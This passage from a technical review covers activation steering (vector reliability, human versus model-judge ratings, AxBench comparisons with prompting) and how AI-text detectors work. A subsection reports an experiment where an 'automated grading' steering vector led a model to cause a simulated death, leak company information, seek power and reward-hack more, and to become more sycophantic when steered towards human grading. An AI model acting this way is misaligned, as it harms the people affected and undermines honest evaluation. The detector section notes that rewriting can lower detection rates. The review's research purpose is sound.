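One predictor was how well the activation differences agreed with each other. For each pair of answers, Braun subtracted one answer's activation from the other's and measured the cosine similarity between this difference and the final steering vector. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Behaviours with a higher average cosine had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, the differences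 were widely scattered, and some were at right angles to the steering vector.

How closely the training differences agree in direction can't be judged from the steering vector alone. Suppose one behaviour has training differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), and another has (2, 6) and (2, −6). Both average to the steering vector (2, 0), but the cosine between each difference and that vector is 0.89 for the first behaviour and 0.32 for the second. For the second behaviour, most of the difference between the two answers in each pair cancels out in the average, and the vector keeps only the small part that the pairs share.

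The other predictor was how well the vector's direction separated the two kinds of answers. Braun measured how far each training activation lay along that direction and computed the discriminability index:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. If the averages are 2 units apart and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, $d'$ is only 1. With normally distributed positions, these values correspond to AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.76. Behaviours with a higher $d'$ were more reliably steerable.

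Braun's explanation is that a single direction approximates some behaviours well and others poorly. If the model represents a behaviour differently in different contexts, a fixed vector will suit some of those contexts better than others. Two further results support this. For most behaviours, a vector built from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector built from 500, so too little data was not the main problem. When Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompts, with and without instructions or examples, the vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

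Both predictors take little compute and can be calculated before generating any text, so they are useful for screening out bad vectors. But they rate a vector as a whole and don't identify which prompts it will fail on. They were also found using one model choosing between two answer tokens. In a free-form response, each steered word affects the words after it, so a vector that looks reliable on the first token could still have uneven effects over a paragraph.

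## What human readers and model judges notice

Konen and colleagues scored the emotion in steered text with a classifier and left human ratings to later work. The same group, at the German Aerospace Center, has since collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*).

### Which emotions readers perceived

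The researchers steered a variant of Llama 3 8B towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise, using vectors derived from labelled Reddit comments. They chose this variant because it had responded better to steering than the standard model in early tests, so other models may respond less. They added the vector to every layer at once, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35.

The model responded to 19 open-ended prompts, such as "Write a letter to your parents". Ten native English speakers who had passed a short test of recognising emotions in writing rated the texts for each prompt. Each person read 48 texts, one for every combination of emotion and strength, and rated each from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for comprehensibility. Nobody rated whether a text seemed human or machine-written.

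The first two columns of numbers show how strongly readers perceived the target emotion. The other three are effect sizes, explained below.

| Emotion | α = 0 | α = 0.35 | Target | Strength | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.616 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.540 | 0.113 | 0.179 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.618 | 0.223 | 0.125 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.461 | 0.097 | 0.117 |
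| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.396 | 0.068 | 0.098 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The effect sizes are values of partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

where $SS$ is a sum of squares, a measure of variation. In the row for disgust, the target effect shows how much the disgust ratings depended on which emotion the researchers had steered towards. The strength effect shows how much they changed with α, averaged over all six targets. The interaction shows whether α mattered more for some targets than for others.

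The interaction is the best guide to whether stronger steering made the intended emotion more noticeable. If disgust ratings rose when the researchers steered towards disgust and fell equally when they steered towards joy, the two changes would cancel out in the strength effect but not in the interaction. The paper's abstract cites 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear as the strongest effects of moderate steering. These are target effects, and joy's is slightly larger, but disgust and fear have the largest interactions.

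Steering towards surprise didn't work, probably not because of a lack of data, since the surprise vector came from 5,839 comments and the successful fear vector from only 814. Readers also disagreed about how surprised a text sounded. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a ten-person average was 0.28 for surprise and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the other five emotions. Even for those five, a single reader's rating had a reliability of only 0.24 to 0.43, so one person's impression is weak evidence of how a text comes across.

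Comprehensibility depended more on steering strength than any of the emotion ratings did, with an effect size of 0.488. It stayed almost constant up to a strength of about 0.15 and then fell.

| α | Disgust | Comprehensibility (disgust texts) | Fear | Comprehensibility (fear texts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.97 | 2.53 | 5.43 |
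| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

A strength of 0.15 is therefore safe but not very effective, producing only about a third of the rise in disgust and fear seen at 0.35. For fear, 0.25 looks like a better compromise, since the emotion rating was 3.2 points higher than without steering and comprehensibility was only 0.6 points lower.

In the paper's examples, steering changed the facts as well as the phrasing, although the paper compares style to a filter that changes only the phrasing. When the prompt asked for a typical family day in the 1980s, the unsteered model described spaghetti and meatballs followed by *The Cosby Show*. When steered towards anger at α = 0.2, it described a mother who couldn't afford a washing machine and children who had to wear the same clothes every day. Readers may have responded to these details as much as to the wording.

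Readers also perceived emotions that the researchers hadn't aimed for. Steering towards anger raised the average disgust rating from 0.70 to 2.68, almost as high as the anger rating. The automatic classifier mostly showed no such overlap. Diallo and colleagues suggest that people perceive emotions in a more complex way, but the scales also differ. The classifier's probabilities must sum to 1, so a higher score for one emotion leaves less for the rest, while readers could rate a text highly for both anger and disgust.

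### Do automatic scores match human ratings?

Diallo and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.776 between human and automatic ratings of emotion, with a range of 0.157 to 0.985, although the abstract describes this as agreement about quality. For each emotion, they averaged the human ratings and the classifier scores at each of the eight steering strengths, then correlated the two sets of averages. They give no correlation for comprehensibility.

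The classifier's reported accuracy on a balanced test set was only 66%. Its scores could still correlate well with readers' ratings because the averages of both tend to rise with steering strength, α. Replacing the classifier's scores with α shows how much this matters. The last column comes from the paper's published averages.

| Emotion | Readers and classifier | Readers and α |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.99 | 0.97 |
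| Fear | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Sadness | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Joy | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Anger | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Steering strength predicts the average human rating about as well as the classifier's score does, and much better for anger. The correlations between classifier scores and human ratings are therefore little evidence that the classifier can predict which of two texts at the same strength readers would find sadder or more frightening.

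The automatic comprehensibility scores came from the same Llama model that had written the texts. Its ratings began to fall at about the same steering strength as the readers' did, which is encouraging, but a model may be a poor judge of its own mistakes. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that steering research often uses one model both to generate and to evaluate text. The model was also given a definition of comprehensibility based on clarity and logic, while the readers had to decide for themselves what the word meant.

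*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compared human ratings with those of a model judge, Qwen 2.5 32B. In the study, 23 people rated 296 responses from four steering methods and an unsteered model, answering the same three questions as the judge about the concept, the instruction and fluency. People and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order. Comparing scores for individual responses is a harder test, and there the rank correlation between human and judge scores was 0.55 for both the concept and the instruction but only 0.19 for fluency.

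Part of the problem with fluency was that the raters gave 77% of responses the top score, which left little variation to correlate. The judge gave most responses 1 out of 2. Luikham found the opposite bias, with a judge that scored incoherent answers far higher than a human rater did. Correcting for a judge's bias requires checking it on the kind of text in question. Human ratings are noisy as well. Most responses in Xenos and colleagues' study had only one rater, and when several people rated the same response, they gave identical concept scores only 55% of the time.

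The instructions to raters also affect what such a study can detect. Xenos and colleagues told people to ignore whether the concept belonged in the response, because otherwise raters marked down text where it seemed out of place. This makes sense for measuring how much of the concept is present, but a high score doesn't show that the text would seem natural to an ordinary reader, who might well notice a sudden reference to fishing in an answer about something else.

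Two model judges can also agree on the overall result but disagree about individual texts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model compare steered answers with unsteered ones. Their estimates of how well the best method worked were almost identical, at 15.4 and 15.3 percentage points. Yet across 7,200 comparisons, they chose the same label (steered, unsteered or tie) only 59% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

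$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here $p_e$ was about 0.33 and kappa was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Model judges and human annotators agree more when the question is simpler. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, a judge labelled outputs as understeered, successfully steered or oversteered, and its agreement with human annotators on 600 outputs had a kappa of 0.83. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a judge and one human annotator agreed 94% of the time on whether a concept was present.

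*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) asked people to check a model judge's labels on 100 texts from diffusion language models, which generate text differently from most language models. The annotators agreed with 99% of the judge's labels for sentiment, 97% for topic, 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. For texts that the study classed as informal, agreement was only 55%. These figures may be too high, because the annotators marked whether they agreed with each label instead of choosing their own.

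Model judges can also exaggerate differences between methods. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compared its authors' preferences with GPT-4o's on pairs of texts steered towards emotions. Both followed the same broad pattern, but the authors' margins were smaller. A model judge is therefore more useful for ranking methods than for estimating how large a difference readers would notice.

### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

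Much of the evidence on steering and prompting comes from AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues that covers 500 concepts. For each concept, a Gemma 2 model responds to ten instructions at 14 steering strengths. The responses to five instructions determine the best strength, and the responses to the other five determine the final score.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the judge's 0-to-2 ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency. If a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge produces a fluent, relevant recipe that doesn't mention the bridge, the score is 0, although the ordinary average of the three ratings would be 1.33. This scoring also favors methods that are consistent across responses. Suppose two methods always get 2 for the instruction and fluency. If one gets 1 for the concept in every response, and the other gets 2 in half its responses and 0 in the rest, their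 average concept ratings are the same, but their overall scores average 1.5 and 1.

The lowest score above zero is 1, which a response gets when all three of its ratings are 1. So if the average score is below 1, the share of responses that scored zero is at least 1 minus that average.

| Method | Average score | Responses that scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | at least 10% |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 | at least 25% |
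| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.543 | at least 45% |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | at least 76% |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | at least 83% |
| Linear classifier | 0.098 | at least 90% |

With simple steering vectors, at least three-quarters of the responses failed completely on one of the three questions, even when the steering strength was chosen for each concept. At one layer of the 2-billion-parameter model, the trained vector scored 0.633, close to the 0.698 for prompting. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the score for prompting rose to about 1.07, and the trained vector's score didn't rise as much. With every method, stronger steering made responses less relevant to the instruction.

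Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer an explanation for the gap. They fed a model the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a version that computes a separate strength for each token:

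$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned. Trained to imitate the effects of prompting, the best versions compared favourably with prompting itself on AxBench.

Yang and colleagues also tested this method. It raised Gemma 2 9B's concept rating by 1.30 points but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. This is compatible with AxBench's results because the only side effects AxBench measures are fluency and relevance, while Yang and colleagues also measured mathematics, general knowledge and safety. When they gave steered models prompts in other languages, the target concept often still appeared, but fluency and relevance declined more.

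The method of Xenos and colleagues is simpler. It starts from a difference of means and removes directions along which texts about other concepts also vary. On AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for the plain difference of means and 1.03 for prompting. But on 100-point scales, it beat prompting at expressing emotions (89.4 against 76.7) and personality traits (82.4 against 70.4). The comparison somewhat favours steering, since the researchers picked the best-scoring steering strength but used one short instruction as the prompt. Still, the results suggest that prompting's advantage is greatest for introducing topics and smaller, or absent, for tone.

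Steering with this method may also last longer in a conversation than a system prompt. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93% to 80% with this method and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. With the plain difference of means, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself. The test covered only five concepts.

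*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that prompting was better at adding concepts but worse at removing them. It also found that instruction-tuned models were hard to steer. When steered, they still followed the prompt and wrote fluently, but their text contained hardly more of the target concept than before.

### When a vector's label is misleading

A direction that detects a concept in text doesn't necessarily produce that concept when used for steering. In AxBench, linear classifiers detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.940, but using their weights as steering vectors gave a steering score of only 0.098. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected a concept raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) chose features by their effect on the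 model's output instead of by the texts that activate them, which nearly tripled steering scores.

A vector can also contain something its label doesn't cover. Xenos and colleagues built vectors for ten concepts from data in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. Measured from the average of all concepts, these vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for that topic group, so about 72% of their squared length lay along it. They scored 0.306 on AxBench, compared with 0.565 for vectors built from balanced data. Subtracting the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the original vectors had contained the concept as well.

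#### A vector for automated grading

The 2026 experiment *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* shows how hard a vector can be to interpret when, unlike in that test, nobody knows beforehand what it contains. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one said that a script would verify the answer and the other that a person would evaluate it. The researchers took the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt at the last prompt token, and added it at every token in layer 36. Positive strengths steer towards automated grading and negative strengths towards human grading.

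Steering with this vector changed behaviour with no obvious connection to grading. When steered towards automated grading, the model more often caused a man's death or leaked company information in simulated workplace scenarios. In text-based adventure games, it killed and sought power more often but deceived less. It also did worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, sometimes reasoning that a trivia quiz would count the popular wrong answer as correct.

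Steering towards human grading made the model worse in some ways. It became more sycophantic on three benchmarks and cheated more on one coding test. At high strengths, it sometimes responded to mathematics problems with warm, conversational prose and never committed to an answer.

The researchers think that the vector switches the model between personas, with a more ruthless one for tasks that a program will grade. A reply to the post pointed out that the prompts changed both who grades the answer and what earns a high grade, since a program usually checks whether an answer is correct, while a person rates how good it is. The vector could therefore represent either difference or both.

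To separate these, the author of the reply wrote prompts for all four combinations of a machine (M) or human (H) evaluator and a criterion of correctness (C) or overall quality (Q). Using the average activation for each combination gives two directions:

$$v_{\text{evaluator}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(MC - HC) + (MQ - HQ)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{criterion}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(MC - MQ) + (HC - HQ)\big]$$

The evaluator and criterion directions add up to $MC - HQ$, the contrast in the original experiment. The original vector had a cosine similarity of 0.66 with the evaluator direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction, so it was a mixture with slightly more of the criterion. Its similarity to a vector for ruthless versus ethical behaviour was only 0.02, so comparing directions would not have revealed that steering with the original vector could make the model act more ruthlessly.

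The author then removed the overlap between the two directions and steered with each one separately. Each cell shows the result at strength −0.1, then at +0.1. The reward-hacking gap measures how far the model pursued a high grade at the expense of a good answer.

| Vector | Caused a death | Leaked information | Reward-hacking gap | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% → 88% | 72% → 88% | 13 → 23 | 0.870 → 0.823 |
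| Evaluator only | 72% → 72% | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 | 0.870 → 0.838 |
| Criterion only | 56% → 78% | 50% → 92% | 18 → 15 | 0.848 → 0.842 |
| Random | 66% → 72% | 78% → 62% | 18 → 17 | 0.841 → 0.851 |

Harmful actions depended on the criterion, while reward hacking and, less clearly, truthfulness depended on the evaluator. The evidence for leaking is weaker than the original vector's 16-percentage-point effect suggests, because the random vector changed the rate by the same amount in the opposite direction. At strengths of ±0.3, the random vector changed the rate by 46 points, so large changes in these scenarios can come from disturbing the model in almost any direction.

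The two parts can also cancel each other out. On a 100-point scale for Machiavellian personality, the unsteered model scored 34. At +0.3, the evaluator direction raised this to 44 and the criterion direction lowered it to 27, while the original vector left it at 34. Someone who tested only the original vector in this setup would have concluded that it had nothing to do with the trait.

The original researchers then tested a vector that contrasted human grading with no mention of grading. Steering towards human grading again reduced harmful actions in the workplace scenarios, but steering away from it didn't increase them. The vector's negative direction evidently didn't represent automated grading. Researchers need to test the negative direction separately, even if a vector's label suggests an obvious opposite.

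A steering vector's label, such as "automated grading" or "human-sounding" text, describes the texts used to build the vector, and only measurements of the output can show what the vector changes.

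## What AI-text detectors measure

AI-text detectors cannot observe who wrote a text, so they measure some other property, such as how predictable the words are. They work only as long as that property differs between machine-written and human-written text. Likelihood methods use a scoring model's next-token probabilities, trained classifiers learn from labelled examples, and other detectors count features of style or use a model's hidden activations. Because detectors measure different properties, steering could change one detector's score and leave another's unchanged.

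### Likelihood and rank

The simplest score is the mean log-likelihood per token, $\ell(x) = -\log \mathrm{PPL}(x)$. A high value counts as evidence that a machine wrote the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) argues that a language model reflects the combined habits of many writers and so tends to produce statistically likely words, while one person chooses words to express a particular meaning.

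The decoding method also affects how well this score separates machine text from human text. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested the score on news articles, computing it with the same model that wrote the machine texts. AUROC was 0.83 when that model sampled from all tokens and 0.92 when the least likely tokens were excluded.

Rank methods sort the vocabulary by probability at each position and record where the actual token comes in the list. If $r_i$ is that rank, the log-rank score is

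$$R(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log r_i$$

and a low value suggests machine text. Because of the logarithm, moving from rank 1 to 2 matters as much as moving from 100 to 200. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests, log-rank did slightly better than log-likelihood on news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories.

In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) compared human and machine answers to English questions in two datasets. The machine answers came from ChatGPT in HC3 and from Mistral 7B in ELI5. Machine answers tend to be longer, so they matched each human answer with a machine answer of similar length. With the smallest GPT-2 as the scoring model, median perplexity in HC3 was 44.3 for human answers and 11.4 for ChatGPT's. Across five scoring models and both datasets, machine answers had 0.24 to 0.45 times the perplexity of human answers, and perplexity alone distinguished the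 two with an AUROC of about 0.89 to 0.93. Larger scoring models were not consistently better.

These results cover one type of writing and two older models. Perplexity is much less effective at detecting text from some newer models.

### Comparing a word with its alternatives

Perplexity also depends on the subject. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem, after a prompt asking for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable given the prompt, but a detector has only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysics" are unlikely to appear together, so the text can look human.

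Several detectors correct for this by comparing the text with alternatives to it. DetectGPT makes about a hundred slightly altered copies, in which a second model has replaced some of the words, and computes

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\log p(\tilde{x})\big]$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is an altered copy. Machine text tends to be near a local peak of the model's probability, so most small changes make it less likely. Changes to human text can move its probability either way. Mitchell and colleagues call this a test of probability curvature, since the probability falls away on all sides of a peak.

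Fast-DetectGPT leaves the text as it is and considers the other tokens that could have appeared at each position. If one model does all the scoring,

$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

where $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when a token is drawn at random at every position, with the preceding text unchanged. Since $-\tilde{\mu}$ is the entropy of the model's predictions, the numerator is log-likelihood plus entropy. Bao and colleagues report typical scores of about 3 for machine text and 0 for human text. Random draws average 0 by construction, so a score of 3 means the words are more probable than random draws would be. The method is about 340 times faster than DetectGPT, and on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 it had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.72.

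Binoculars uses two closely related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under the first by the log cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising the first model's predictions are to the second:

$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \log p_1(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \sum_z p_1(z \mid x_{<i}) \log p_2(z \mid x_{<i})}$$

Low Binoculars scores suggest machine text. ChatGPT's paragraph about the capybara had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. But its Binoculars score was 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so the detector correctly classified it as machine text.

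To see how these corrections work, suppose one text has "happy" after "I feel", with the same probabilities as before (0.7 for "okay", 0.2 for "happy" and 0.1 for "ecstatic"). Another text, on a strange subject, has a word with a probability of 0.12, where four other words are equally likely and 20 more have a probability of 0.02 each. For Binoculars, assume that both models give the same probabilities.

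| Score for the single word | "happy" | Word in the strange text | More machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −1.61 | −2.12 | "happy" |
| Fast-DetectGPT | −1.15 | 0.82 | word in the strange text |
| Binoculars | 2.01 | 0.75 | word in the strange text |

"Happy" has the higher probability, but words sampled after "I feel" have an average log-probability of −0.80, so "happy" is less likely than usual for its position. In the strange text the average is −2.84, so a word at −2.12 is more likely than usual. Real detectors combine hundreds of these comparisons.

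### Where likelihood scores fail

A low Binoculars score means that a similar language model could easily have produced the text, which can also be true of human writing. The US Constitution scored 0.76 because models have largely memorised it, and two more of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested were also classified as machine-written. A high score doesn't mean that a text sounds human, since random sequences of tokens averaged 1.35, compared with about 1 for human text.

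A change of style that any reader would notice can have little effect on a detector's score. When Hans and colleagues prompted a Llama 2 model to write like a pirate, the Binoculars detector missed only about 1% more of its texts.

Changing the model can matter far more. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on three newer benchmarks, using Falcon 7B models for scoring. The table shows AUROC for unedited texts. CPD is the paper's own method.

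| Detector | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Binoculars | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CPD | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

AUROC values below 0.5 mean that the detector tended to rank machine text as more human than human text. On GEN, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.03 for text from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, so it separated the two sets almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. The detector assumes that machine text is more predictable than human text. That assumption failed for GPT-OSS-20B but held for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, where the AUROC was 0.78, so reversing the score wouldn't fix the detector.

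CPD measures how much each word depends on distant context. It scores every token twice, once with all the preceding text ($p$) and once with only the previous token ($q$), and computes

$$\delta_i = \log\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term is how much the earlier context raised the log-probability of the actual token. The second is the average rise over tokens drawn from $p$. CPD sums the differences between the two terms and divides by their expected standard deviation, and a high score suggests machine text. It works well across these benchmarks, but not for every model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected only 37% of the texts from GPT-OSS-20B.

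Another recent variant, *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), compares a text's perplexity before and after shuffling its sentences. Perplexity varies less among machine texts than among human texts before shuffling, and more afterwards. La Cava and Tagarelli call the method zero-shot, meaning that it needs no training on labelled examples, but it does need labelled data to fit a statistical distribution to human and machine texts in each domain.

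A detector with a relatively high AUROC can also perform poorly at the thresholds people would use. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) tested detectors on RAID, a benchmark with eight kinds of writing, including news, recipes and poetry. Log-likelihood had a higher AUROC than Binoculars, 0.78 against 0.72. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, log-likelihood found only 8% of the machine-written texts, while Binoculars found 37%.

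#### Edited text

Editing replaces some of the words whose probabilities these methods measure. Mitchell and colleagues simulated human revision by having another model replace short passages. DetectGPT's AUROC declined as the share of replaced text grew, but it was still above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced.

When a text has mixed authorship, evaluators first have to decide what the detector should find. HART includes human drafts that a model edited, and machine drafts that a model, a tool or a person later revised to sound more human. Tang and colleagues grouped the same texts both by who wrote the draft and by whether the final wording was human or machine. CPD had an AUROC of 0.89 for the origin of the draft, but only 0.66 for the final wording, the lowest of eight detectors. CPD evidently responds to some property of the draft that remains after rewording. The evidence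 for this is weaker among edited texts alone, where its AUROC for the origin of the draft was 0.77.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier takes the text itself as input and learns which patterns separate labelled human and machine examples. Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders, language models that represent a whole text instead of predicting its next token, to output the probability that a machine had written the text. When the training and test texts came from the same dataset, four of the five had an AUROC of at least 0.994.

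The detectors performed worse when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The table shows the most and least robust encoders, along with two classifiers that use counted features.

| Detector | Train and test on HC3 | Train on HC3, test on ELI5 | Train on ELI5, test on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa encoder | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.966 |
| DeBERTa encoder | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| 22 counted features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.634 |
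| Over 60 features | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.885 |

The two datasets differ in the kind of question and the model that wrote the machine answers. Another test suggests that for RoBERTa the kind of text mattered more than the model. After training on ChatGPT's answers in HC3, RoBERTa had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on HC3 answers from each of five other models.

A detector with a high AUROC on a new dataset may still need a new threshold. When RoBERTa moved from HC3 to ELI5, its AUROC was still 0.974, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 80% because it gave the human answers an average score of 0.41. DeBERTa gave them an average of 0.85, and its accuracy was 57%, not much better than guessing.

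No detector family was consistently the most reliable on new text. Jiang and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on one collection and tested it on EvoBench, which contains several other kinds of writing. On biomedical text, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.91 for plain log-likelihood. In a category of short texts labelled "harmful", RoBERTa scored 0.95 and log-likelihood 0.57.

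Jiang and colleagues' detector combines the two approaches. It learns one artificial prompt that makes machine text more likely and another that makes human text more likely, then scores a text by the difference between its log-likelihoods under the two prompts. Using these prompts in place of the unknown original raised the average AUROC to 0.98 on EvoBench and 0.96 on RAID.

Light rewriting by another model can make text easier for trained classifiers to detect. Baidya and colleagues had a small Qwen model rewrite ChatGPT's and Mistral's answers, then tested the five encoders on both datasets. Light rewriting increased AUROC in nine of the ten comparisons, although they report that it never reduced AUROC. The rewriting model probably added its own patterns. Heavier rewriting reduced AUROC below its original value in eight of the ten.

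Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that two commercial detectors classified most text from base models as human, but not text from the instruction-tuned versions. This suggests that current detectors largely respond to traces of instruction tuning, which trains models to act as assistants.

### Counted features

Some classifiers use a list of measurements instead of the full text. Baidya and colleagues' first list had 22, including average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, punctuation, repetition, contractions and hedging words. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on these measurements. It did well on data similar to its training data but poorly on new data, with an AUROC as low as 0.63. Features such as sentence length depend heavily on the kind of text, so a rule learned from one website's answers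 may not work on another's.

The longer list added readability formulas, parts of speech, grammatical structure and stock phrases such as "it is worth noting". It also included the perplexity of individual sentences, which makes the detector partly a likelihood method. One of the most useful features was the coefficient of variation of these perplexities, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. It is 0.14 for three sentences with perplexities of 10, 12 and 14, and 0.61 for three with perplexities of 10, 40 and 70. Predictability tends to vary less from sentence to sentence in machine text than in human text.

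A feature-based detector, unlike an encoder, lets users see which features produced a high score. Steering for style can change many of these features directly.

### People as detectors

People can also be good detectors if they know what to look for. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked readers to classify non-fiction articles as human or machine. Every machine article had the same title and subtitle as a human one. Four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, labeled 57% of the machine articles and 52% of the human ones as machine-written, which is close to guessing. Their average confidence was still 4.0 out of 5.

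Five people who often used these models for writing did far better, without any training or feedback. On the same articles, they identified an average of 93% of the machine texts and flagged only about 3% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, half of which were written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro.

Other frequent users may not be this accurate, because the researchers recruited four of the five readers for having backgrounds similar to one who had done exceptionally well. Individual accuracy also varied much more than the accuracy of the majority vote. One reader identified only 17% of the o1-pro articles because this reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer.

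The experts explained each decision, and the researchers used GPT-4o to sort the explanations by the cues they mentioned.

| Cue | Share of explanations | Typical sign of machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "not only ... but also", or lists of exactly three items |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | no errors, little variety |
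| Originality | 24% | safe, generic ideas |
| Quotations | 22% | every speaker sounds the same |
| Clarity | 20% | too much explanation |

These shares measure how often the experts mentioned each cue, not how much it helped them. The experts also mentioned vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for human articles they wrongly flagged as AI-generated. The less experienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the models overused. That knowledge can go out of date as models change.

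The experts' majority vote identified all 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles, while Binoculars identified 60% and Fast-DetectGPT 57%. Paraphrasing changes the exact words, and so the word probabilities these two detectors rely on, but it can leave generic ideas and identical-sounding quotations in place. The commercial detector Pangram also identified all 30, so a trained classifier can pick up such patterns too.

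Asking a language model whether a text is machine-written is less reliable. In Baidya and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini had an AUROC of 0.85 on HC3 and 0.91 on ELI5, but models with under 2 billion parameters were mostly close to chance. Russell and colleagues gave the larger GPT-4o a guide to the experts' cues and asked it to reason step by step. It still did worse than the experts, finding 78% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagging 11% of the human ones.

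The table lists the property that each kind of detector depends on.

| Kind of detector | Property of the text |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood and rank | how predictable the words are to the scoring model |
| DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars | how predictable the words are compared with alternatives |
| CPD | how much earlier context raises the probability of the words, compared with the average rise |
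| Perplexity after shuffling | how predictability changes when the sentences are out of order |
| Trained classifiers | any pattern that separated the training texts, including patterns specific to their subject or source |
| Counted features | the listed features, such as sentence length, stock phrases and variation in perplexity |
| Experienced readers | vocabulary, sentence structure, originality and other cues they have learned |

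## Directions inside a model that separate human and machine text

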